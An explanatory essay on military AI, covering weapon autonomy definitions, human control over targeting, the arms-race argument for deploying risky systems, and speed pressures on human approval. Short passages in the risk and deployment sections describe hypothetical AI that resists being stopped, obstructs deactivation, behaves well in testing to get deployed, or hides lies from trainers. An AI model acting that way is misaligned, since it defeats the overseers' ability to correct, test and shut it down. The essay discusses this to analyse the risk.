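# Military AI and the arms-race argument for deploying risky systems

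## Military AI, degrees of autonomy and human control

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as picking out a vehicle in a satellite image, proposing targets, or steering a drone onto a moving target. Some of it is built into weapons, and much of it runs on ordinary computers in headquarters. Breaking Defense, in *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025), described it as an increasingly routine tool for soldiers, military planners and state-sponsored hackers, only three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

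People disagree about whether states will field military AI that they have reason to distrust. Some argue that nobody gains from a weapon that may fail or attack its own side. Others reply that states in military competition fear falling behind more than they fear the weapon. Both arguments depend on what the systems do and how much a person still decides, which vary widely between systems.

### The targeting cycle

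An attack is part of a long staff process called the targeting cycle, in which people detect a possible target, identify it, obtain approval, attack, and assess the results. For targets that appear at short notice, US forces divide the cycle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a handbook page from The Lightning Press.

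An attack on a mobile missile launcher might go through six steps. A drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees (find). Analysts work out what it is and exactly where it stands (fix), and they keep sensors on it when it drives off (track). Staff officers choose a weapon, check the rules of engagement and ask a commander for approval (target). A crew fires (engage), and analysts study new pictures to see whether the launcher still works (assess). US doctrine calls targeting deliberate when planners have enough notice to add the target to a schedule of missions, and dynamic when they don't. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. The distinction depends on how much time is available before the attack, which also limits how much anyone can check.

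Militaries use AI as early as the sensing stage, where image-recognition models sort drone and satellite pictures and other software combines the results with further intelligence. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that more than 179 data feeds now run into Maven, and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

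Software can also use the same data to recommend and rank targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cautions that people still work at several points between the raw data and an approved target. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that such tools can also help with nearly any staff problem that involves large volumes of mixed data.

In terminal guidance, which comes much later in the cycle, a small computer on board a drone or missile recognises the target and steers toward it over the last stretch of flight. This matters most when jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats this "last mile targeting" as a separate category because a weapon may have very little autonomy until it loses contact.

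Battle management software spans the whole cycle. It keeps a common picture of the forces on both sides and helps commanders assign sensors and weapons. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for such work, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Cyber operations can follow the same six steps, with a computer network as the target and code as the weapon.

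Arguments about military AI often refer to a human *in* the loop, meaning a person must approve each attack, or a human *on* the loop, meaning the machine starts attacks while a person watches and can stop them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual point of reference is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that a supervisor can override still counts if it needs no further input to attack.

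A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track candidates, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself, so long as the operator chooses the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The same missile is therefore semi-autonomous when sent to attack that formation and autonomous when sent to attack any tank of that model it finds.

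The 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator" in these definitions, as *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes. The change is smaller than it looks, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same core definition but emphasizes what triggers the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) describes a weapon that a person activates and that sensor readings then trigger when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2026). Such a weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts a landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon,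 whereas Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. It falls outside both definitions. The Pentagon's directive excludes systems that are not weapons, as well as autonomous cyber capabilities. The ICRC's definition also leaves out decision support, but the organization lists it separately as one of the three military uses of AI it considers most dangerous.

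### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Many people, including some in the military, believe that US policy requires a person to approve every attack. Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said so in 2021. He was wrong, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also doesn't ban any type of weapon. According to Lawfare, it determines which systems need an extra review.

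The department requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text explains "appropriate", as Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both pointed out. The requirement is a design standard: the weapon must *allow* judgment, but the text doesn't specify when that judgment takes place. A commander who studies a stretch of sea, finds no civilian traffic and switches on an autonomous weapon for an hour has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody will look at the individual targets.

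The other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it belongs to one of a few exempt classes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

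"Meaningful human control" is the standard that campaigners prefer. They want the user to have real control over the attack, which means knowing what the weapon will react to and limiting where and for how long it can react. *Target profiles* (Article 36, 2020) proposes to secure this control through rules on target profiles, combined with duties on the people who use the weapons. But this phrase has no settled meaning either. The ICRC (2021) found broad agreement among experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but much less clarity about what type and degree of control that requires.

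The Pentagon's phrase is about as vague as the campaigners', but they differ in who applies the standard. The Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, and may decide that some weapons need very little human involvement at the moment of attack. Campaigners want a legal limit that would apply regardless of what the weapon's owner thinks appropriate.

### A ship's gun, a drone and a list of targets

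Warships carry close-in weapon systems, radar-guided guns that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so the crew sets the gun to automatic and watches. The Pentagon and the ICRC both class a gun in this mode as an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it is "operator-supervised" and needs no senior review, because it defends a crewed ship from sudden attack by firing at objects. If a sailor has to authorise each burst, the same gun is semi-autonomous. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system against rockets and mortar shells that fits more than one definition depending on its mode.

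A warship's automatic defensive gun attracts little controversy, even though no one makes a decision at the moment it fires. The person who switched it on already knew that an object approaching the ship at the speed and height that trigger the gun is almost certainly a weapon. Mines aside, the ICRC finds that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons in this cautious way, against military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can step in.

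Companies led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supply the Bumblebee drone to Ukraine. Once a person has picked the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Under the directive, it is semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target. The ICRC would not call it an autonomous weapon either, because locking on to a pre-defined target does not meet its definition.

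A change in software alone could invalidate that classification, though. If a drone of this kind loses sight of its tank behind a barn and its software accepts the next tank that comes into view, the drone has selected a target by matching a profile. An observer on the ground could not tell the difference. The Pentagon's definition depends on what a weapon "is intended" to attack. For homing munitions that lock on after launch, it relies on tactics that make it likely, but not certain, that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. According to Transformer, present weapons often keep a human involved because of hardware limits, and sometimes only because of a choice in the software.

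A program might list targets for an officer, who approves each one within seconds. The human is formally fully in the loop, since nothing happens without the officer's approval. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such a program, and IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes this gap as a neglected source of risk.

Manson's figures for Maven allow a rough estimate of how much time officers would have to judge each target. If 5,000 targets a day went to a single desk staffed around the clock, the officer there would have about 17 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on every target would require about 35 officers on duty at all hours, or about seven at the older rate of 1,000 targets a day. These numbers indicate the pressure on reviewers but do not describe any actual headquarters, because real staffs divide the work and a target that Maven processes is still far from an approved strike.

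Lack of time is only part of the problem. An officer in this position may see a set of coordinates, a score and a short summary, and checking them would mean going back to the underlying images and reports. IAPS argues that decision-support systems shape the choice before a person is involved, and that their recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. The officer can remove an entry from the list but cannot see what the software left out. The sailor made one real decision, about a narrow class of objects in a place the crew could survey, while the officer makes a great many nominal ones, possibly about people who live among civilians. The sailor may well have had better grounds for the decision to use force, even though the gun is labelled autonomous and the list is labelled as under human control.

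An officer with an hour to review a target, access to the underlying intelligence and the authority to refuse can exercise as much judgment with targeting software as without it, and perhaps more. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope more AI will catch errors, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. But nobody can tell from the phrase "human in the loop" whether the officer had enough time for that review.

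### Four kinds of risk

In the arms-race argument, a risky system is one that its deployer knows, or has good reason to suspect, may fail, escalate a conflict or act against its operator's intent. An armed force can reduce one of these dangers while making another worse.

Technical failure is the most familiar risk. The Pentagon counts any loss of intended function as a failure, whether it comes from a coding error, jamming, a decoy or a situation that nobody foresaw. It most wants to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The ICRC argues that failure is more likely in war than in peacetime, partly because the enemy is trying to fool the sensors. The Pentagon's directive aims to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The definition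 expressly excludes driving risk to its lowest by never attacking. Much of the arms-race argument concerns what happens to that acceptable level when a rival is moving fast.

Misplaced trust arises when operators rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Software that is right nine times in ten may be working exactly as specified, but it can cause harm when an officer treats it as right every time. Improving the software can make the problem worse, since few people will closely check a recommendation after two hundred good ones. NDTV reports that the US military's own targeting doctrine, which was revised in April 2026 but not published, warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". RUSI sees a related danger that, where people and machines work at different paces, the technology comes to drive the decisions it should support.

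Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows in a way that neither side's leaders chose. For example, two navies might patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats instructed to return fire. If one boat fired a warning burst and another classified it as an attack, both sides could lose vessels before either government heard of it. This could happen even if each boat worked as designed and its operators trusted it no more than they should. The fault would lie in how the two systems interacted, which neither navy could test beforehand because neither had the other's software. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons among the vulnerabilities of autonomous systems.

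Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or operators did not intend. It differs from ordinary failure because a misaligned system may pursue an unintended goal very competently. The concept applies to AI that learns and plans, but hardly to a ship's gun. A system trained to maximise confirmed hits might come to favour targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter. A much more capable system might work around an order to stop, because stopping lowers its score.

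The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to cover such behaviour, but its long list of example causes includes nothing quite like it. The nearest safeguards are a requirement to test for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and a principle that people must be able to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Deactivation works if somebody notices in time and the system does not obstruct it. Unlike a gun, software that can plan, write code and run on many computers at once might be able to obstruct it.

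## The claim that dangerous AI will not be widely deployed, and the arms-race reply

The non-deployment claim is that states and companies will not deploy risky AI at scale, because doing so is against their own interest. An army, for example, has an obvious reason to refuse a drone that may attack its own troops. "At scale" means routine use in large numbers or in many important functions, so a few trials would not refute the claim.

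The claim that dangerous AI will not be widely deployed can hold even if everyone involved acts out of self-interest. A weapon that malfunctions often endangers the side using it, and the commander who chose it has to answer for any deaths. Armed forces also find many faults by testing equipment before they buy thousands of units. Faults that testing misses cause accidents while few units are in use, which makes buyers wary of ordering more. A manufacturer that knowingly sells an unsafe system can also expect lawsuits, new regulation and fewer customers.

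Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* why unsafe technology normally goes unused. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, he argues, people would stop flying. Makers of cleaning robots that killed the family cat would struggle to turn a profit. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Even so, Carlsmith later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10 percent.

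### Who has held the claim

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, comes close to claiming outright that dangerous AI will not be widely deployed. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he imagines a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and offers the remedy "Don't build one." He also dismisses the fear that an AI would wreck the world by pursuing a badly chosen goal, arguing that this would require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control "without testing how it works".

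Pinker also thinks that people who predict technological disaster underrate laws, norms and institutions. Rich democracies could long ago have put monitored cameras in every bar and bedroom, he points out, but their governments lack the will and the means to impose that on people used to speaking freely. This is good evidence about technology that a government would use on its own voters, but weaker evidence about weapons, because voters may want their government to match a foreign rival, and no court or police force has authority over both countries.

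Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). He added that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. In an interview with Gizmodo, he said that rules and laws already keep profit-seeking companies from sending the economy haywire, and that the same would be true of AI. He expected developers to work on safety simply because they want reliable systems.

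In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares AI with aviation. He says nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and sent it across the ocean untested, and he credits decades of careful engineering for the safety of modern airliners. The magazine's editors added a note saying that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error. The comparison shows that a technology can become safer with use, but not that people wait until it is safe. Airlines carried passengers throughout those decades, in planes far more dangerous than today's, because the planes were useful enough to justify the risk.

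In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) makes the more careful argument that giving work to an AI system has two drawbacks. A slightly misaligned system does the job a little worse, and even a perfectly aligned one is harder to rely on if nobody can verify that it is aligned. Where trust matters, people may therefore give the job to a person with simpler tools. She expects the same preference to affect design, since buyers have little reason to want a machine that pursues its goal so single-mindedly that using it causes damage.

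Grace allows that dangerous AI may still be deployed, because a system may be so capable that its owner accepts the loss of trust. She also expects owners to choose systems that are more goal-directed than would be best for society, because some of the side effects will harm other people. Overall, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

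### The decision to deploy

Carlsmith examines the decision itself. He asks why anyone would deploy a system that will in fact seek power in ways its makers never intended. In his account, the people in charge have some belief about how likely the system is to be misaligned. They consider what they stand to gain and lose if it is aligned, and what they stand to gain and lose if it isn't. Then they compare deployment with the alternatives, such as running more tests, retraining the system or scrapping the project. He presents this as a diagram, but it fits on one line:

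deploy if (1 − p) × A + p × M > W

Here p is the probability that the decision-makers assign to misalignment. A is the net value to them of deploying the system if it is aligned, M is the net value if it is misaligned, and W is the value of their best alternative. M can be positive because a misaligned system might make money or solve a problem for years before doing any harm, or because its owners expect to contain the harm.

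The non-deployment claim holds that dangerous systems will not be widely deployed because they are visibly likely to cause terrible harm. Carlsmith identifies several ways in which a decision-maker's calculation can favor deployment instead.

A system's usefulness raises A. Nobody intentionally deploys a system that obviously doesn't work, so Carlsmith worries about systems that perform very well in testing. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows that the chimps might seize power if they got the chance. But during a pandemic, or when a rival is gaining strength, some people will want to use them anyway, and those who refuse will fall behind. This partly answers Pinker's point about testing, because the chimps' owners have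 tested them thoroughly and are tempted by the good results.

M excludes harm to other people unless the deployer cares about it. Suppose a system is worth 10 to its deployer whatever happens, and has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that does 100 of harm to the deployer and 900 to everyone else. The deployer expects to lose 5 and comes out 5 ahead. Society as a whole expects to gain 10 and lose 50. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, but he notes that a very large AI disaster would also hurt the people who caused it, often immediately. Even so, each deployment may add only a little to the danger, and many small risks can accumulate. The gap between harm to the deployer and total harm may be wider in war, because many of the people a faulty weapon endangers are foreign civilians.

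A developer that would gladly spend another year on safety may skip it if a rival could take the lead in the meantime. The rival then has the same reason to cut its own testing, and each cut increases the pressure on the other side. Carlsmith stresses that this spiral is possible, not inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, yet regulation, liability and market forces seem to have kept their safety standards reasonably high. Armed forces face weaker outside checks. The Pentagon, for example, reviews its own autonomous weapons.

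Deception makes p too low. A system that has its own goals, and understands that deployment would help it reach them, has a reason to behave well during testing.

Carlsmith also doubts that early accidents would teach enough caution. He hopes for early "warning shots" of this kind, since weak systems are easier to correct. But people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If trainers penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what will get them caught, so accidents may become rarer before anyone has fixed the underlying fault. And some actors will understand the danger and carry on for profit, power or competitive advantage. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet governments have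 still not curbed emissions adequately.

### The arms-race reply in five premises

These considerations lead to deployment in two quite different ways. Sometimes the owners wrongly believe that a system is safe, which can happen without any rival. At other times they suspect that it is dangerous and use it anyway. The arms-race reply is a prediction about states that suspect the danger:

1. Military AI gives a large advantage, partly through speed.
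2. Rivals are fielding it, or the state believes that they are.
3. Making a system safer costs time or performance.
4. To the leaders who decide, falling behind looks worse than the risk.
5. No trusted agreement holds the rival back.

Therefore, states will deploy risky systems at scale.

The advantage has to come from the risky part of the system. Software that sorts satellite pictures may help an army enormously, but that is no reason to let a drone choose its own targets. The drone has to outperform the best safer arrangement, which will often be a person with good software. Grace explains why even a small margin might matter in a contest. Designers gain little by improving a fork, because forks are already nearly as good as they can be. But when two sides compete, the value of an improvement depends on what the opponent has, so each side can keep gaining from improvements as long as the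 other keeps up. She also points out that both may invest heavily and end up no better off than they started.

A false belief about a rival may be enough to drive an arms build-up. Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He uses the episode to warn against exaggerated fears, including fears about AI, but it also supports the arms-race reply, even if that fear was only one cause among several. The belief does have to concern the right kind of system. A government that thinks its rival uses AI to schedule truck repairs has little reason to rush an autonomous missile into service.

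It is harder to judge how much safety measures put a military at a disadvantage. Reliability is part of performance, as LeCun's remark to Gizmodo implies, and a missile that turns back toward the ship that launched it performs badly. If every safety measure also made weapons faster and cheaper, competition would make them safer. The arms-race reply therefore applies only where safety measures carry some competitive disadvantage, such as delay. Asking a person to confirm each target takes seconds, for example, and testing software against unfamiliar kinds of jamming may take months. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger from AI worse, on the grounds that they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. The advantage of skipping a test will differ between weapons.

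Leaders must judge whether falling behind would be worse than the risk, and their judgment may be poor. The answer also depends on what might go wrong. A government at war might accept a drone that misses one target in five, because artillery misses too. It should be much more reluctant to accept software that could start a second war. Carlsmith notes that people have often risked death for military victory, national strength or an ideology, so even a danger to the leaders' own lives would not rule out deployment. He expects some actors to accept a real but probably not overwhelming chance of their own destruction, especially in a military conflict. But falling behind is not always a disaster. A country under invasion may have only weeks to find a better weapon, while one with a secure nuclear deterrent might lose very little by fielding a drone swarm two years late.

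An agreement does little to reassure a government that suspects its rival of cheating. AI makes that suspicion hard to dispel because an outside observer can't see how autonomous a drone's software makes it. Without an agreement, governments have one less reason to wait, but they aren't forced to deploy.

All five premises also have to be true of the same system at the same time. An army might gain a great deal from targeting software that is easy to make safe, but very little from an autonomous submarine that is extremely hard to make safe. Neither case supports the conclusion, although together they seem to satisfy every premise. If each premise were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. But they are not independent, because a government that expects a huge advantage from a weapon will also find it easier to believe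 that its rival is building one, and will be more afraid of coming second.

### Why a few capable states are enough

The arms-race reply can hold even if only some states give in to the pressure. Carlsmith argues that the number of actors able to build powerful AI will probably grow over time, and that they will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident about their systems, and others will tolerate more risk or think they have more to gain. Even if most are cautious, the rest can still deploy risky systems.

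Suppose that ten states could field a certain risky system, and that each has only a 20 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89 percent. Independence is unrealistic, however, because real states watch each other. They might all hold back for the same reason, such as a well-publicised accident, or one deployment might convince the others that they have to follow. Carlsmith describes how a cautious actor may be tempted to deploy a system that fails the actor's own safety standards because it expects competitors to deploy something worse.

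He also suggests that actors who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least careful actors may end up with the most powerful AI. This tendency has limits, since actors with more money and talent may also be more responsible. A risky system deployed by a great power affects the military planning of every government that might have to fight it, whereas one deployed by a small, isolated army may frighten only its neighbours. The claim that dangerous AI will not be widely deployed is therefore harder to defend for military AI than it first appears, because it requires nearly every major military power to decide against risky systems and keep to that decision.

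### The difference between "will" and "should"

The arms-race reply is a prediction that states will deploy risky systems because their rivals will, whereas the race justification is the normative claim that they *ought* to for that reason. People often shift from one claim to the other, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose a navy wants to field uncrewed boats that choose their own targets, although the boats sometimes fired on fishing vessels in trials. Its intelligence service reports that a rival is about to field similar boats, and the government approves the purchase, but the rival had cancelled its boats a year earlier. The arms-race argument correctly predicted that fear of falling behind would lead the state to deploy, but it failed to justify the decision because the rival was not going to deploy. Now suppose instead that the report was accurate and the boats would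 have prevented a worse war, but parliament refused to pay for them after seeing pictures of the fishing vessels. The state then arguably had good reason to deploy, although the prediction that it would do so was false.

### How experts rate competitive pressure

One large study gives an idea of how seriously specialists take competition as a source of danger, though opinion surveys can't settle whether states will deploy risky weapons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

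The experts considered 24 risks from AI, and each rated the severity of only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue existing practices, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

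"Competitive dynamics" covered AI developers or "state-like actors" that race to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
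| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for competitive dynamics under existing practices is 12.0 to 21.6 percent, so the exact order of these risks means little. The ranking also depends on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most frequent answers.

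The percentages warrant caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Domain experts also tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. About four in five participants came from Europe or North America. The category also combines companies racing for customers with governments racing for weapons, so the study supports the general idea that competition erodes safety but does not show how strongly it does so in armed forces.

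The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent was among the largest in the study. It may mean that the experts think races are fairly easy to slow down, although Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high starting values had more room to fall. The lower figure also assumes that governments make the effort. If the arms-race reply is right, military rivals will be reluctant to make that effort while they don't trust each other to do the same.

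## Speed of attack and the removal of human approval

The first premise of the arms-race reply is that military AI gives a large advantage, partly through speed. Speed matters in war because targets move. A truck carrying a missile launcher at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) can be anywhere within 900 metres of its last sighting after one minute, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. After ten minutes the radius is 9 kilometres and the area about 254 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so an army that halves its delay has a quarter as much ground to search. Roads and hills limit where the truck can go, but the search area still grows with delay.

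The value of speed also depends on how fast the enemy is. When two artillery batteries find each other at the same moment, the one that finishes its targeting cycle first may destroy the other before it fires. A four-minute cycle that beats an enemy who needs ten minutes is too slow against one who needs two. Scale AI warns in *Agentic Warfare* that American forces risk entering a "machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset". The company sells AI to the US military and would profit from the remedy, but its point about relative speed is still valid.

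Human approval becomes the slowest step as software speeds up the others. Suppose a staff needs 20 minutes to find, identify and track a target and choose a weapon, and a commander then takes two minutes to approve the strike. Approval accounts for about 9 percent of the total time. If software cuts the first 20 minutes to 20 seconds, approval accounts for about 86 percent. Dropping approval would have shortened the original cycle only slightly, but it would make the automated cycle seven times as fast. An army that never planned to remove people may therefore come under growing pressure to do so as it automates the other steps. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) names this "decision compression", along with automation, as a main source of friction in modern targeting.

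### Twenty drones in fifty seconds

Suppose twenty attack drones fly toward an airbase at 40 metres a second, and the base's radar detects them at 2 kilometres. The defenders have 2,000 / 40 = 50 seconds to respond. An operator who needs 10 seconds to look at each drone and approve a shot can approve shots at only five of the twenty, the fifth just as the drones arrive.

One operator could approve fire on all twenty drones if the radar detected them early enough. Twenty approvals take 200 seconds, and the drones fly 8 kilometres in that time. A better radar is therefore one way to keep human approval, although small drones that fly low behind trees and buildings are hard to detect that far out. If the radar can't be improved, the base can change who approves what. The table assumes that the guns hit every target they are cleared to fire at.

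| Arrangement | Drones cleared | What a person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 5 of 20 | Whether to shoot this drone | Fifteen drones get through |
| Four operators approve each shot | 20 of 20 | Whether to shoot this drone | 200 drones would require 40 operators |
| One operator approves the group | 20 of 20 | Whether this formation is hostile | A harmless aircraft may be in the group |
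| A commander approves a zone in advance | 20 of 20 | Where, when and at what the guns may fire | Something harmless may enter the zone |
| Full autonomy | 20 of 20 | Whether to field the system at all | The guns may fire where nobody has checked |

Adding operators works only up to a point. Attack drones can be cheap, while trained operators are expensive, so the attacker can usually add drones faster than the defender can add operators. Quicker approvals also help, since at five seconds each, one operator can clear ten drones. But an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before a machine carries out a lethal attack. However, it would exempt time-critical defensive systems and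 let commanders waive the rule, so the minimum would probably not apply at this airbase.

Approving the whole formation takes one decision and leaves 40 seconds for firing. The weapon would arguably still count as semi-autonomous. But the approval is sound only if the software has grouped the targets correctly. If it has grouped twenty radar contacts and one is a police helicopter, ten seconds may not be enough for the operator to notice.

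A commander can instead decide before the attack, for example by allowing the guns to fire at anything small, low and fast inside a marked zone for the next six hours. Controllers then keep friendly aircraft out of the zone. The guns are now autonomous weapons, like a warship's guns in automatic mode. An operator can watch and stop them, but checking twenty drones still takes 200 seconds, so the guns will fire at most of the drones before anyone has checked them.

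This reverses what happens to the drones that nobody has time to check. If every shot needs approval, they get through. If the operator can only call a halt, the guns shoot them. Let q be the probability that an unchecked object is harmless, H the harm from letting a hostile drone through, and F the harm from shooting down something harmless. Shooting is then the less harmful policy on average when:

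(1 − q) × H > q × F

At a remote base under attack, the chance q that a shot would be wrongful might be 1 percent, and shooting is better unless a wrongful shot is more than 99 times as bad as a drone getting through. Next to a busy civilian airport, q might be 30 percent, and the threshold falls to about 2.3 times.

Full autonomy would also let the system decide when and where to be active. This would save time only if an attack began while the zone was switched off, because guns in an active, approved zone already fire without waiting for a person. The drone example is therefore a strong argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a much weaker one for removing people from those earlier decisions.

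### Why planned strikes are different

The case for speed is strongest in defence against mass attack, because the enemy sets the deadline and the targets are mostly machines in airspace that the defender can keep clear. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there the next day, so a strike on one can wait for human approval. If planners spend two days preparing the strike, a ten-second approval adds about 0.006 percent to that time, and an hour of review adds about 2 percent.

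Planners can review a list of buildings weeks before an attack, check for changes on the day, and add reviewers if approval becomes a bottleneck. That can happen when a campaign has thousands of targets, as the American one against Iran did in 2026, and the attacker wants to hit many of them in the first hours, before the enemy disperses. The speed argument is stronger for a mobile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but a one-minute approval still leaves most of that time for the strike.

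Jamming is a separate argument for autonomy, because it cuts the operator off from the drone no matter how much time there is to decide. The operator can still choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area, which solves part of this problem.

Much of the worry in Washington concerns target lists and plans, where a person usually has more time than an air-defence crew. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* on a September hearing where critics said people may be unable to keep up with the checks. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank,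 told the magazine this would be a "big change".

### What the Pentagon has written and said

The US military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new version isn't classified, but the latest publicly available edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Bloomberg reviewed the new version, and its account, carried by NDTV, includes a sentence very close to the arms-race reply: the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

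That sentence belongs to a new chapter on the future of targeting, and "may require" is a hedged forecast, not an order to buy anything. The doctrine also forecasts a change from current practice, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. In the airbase example, the guns would fire at targets even when nobody had time to check them.

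The writers acknowledged that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but didn't supply any. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tools they use. This responsibility does not require anyone to approve each shot, since a commander could meet it by approving a zone in advance.

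When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a forecast. It also leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. It is hard to reconcile with warships' automatic guns, unless the official didn't count those as AI.

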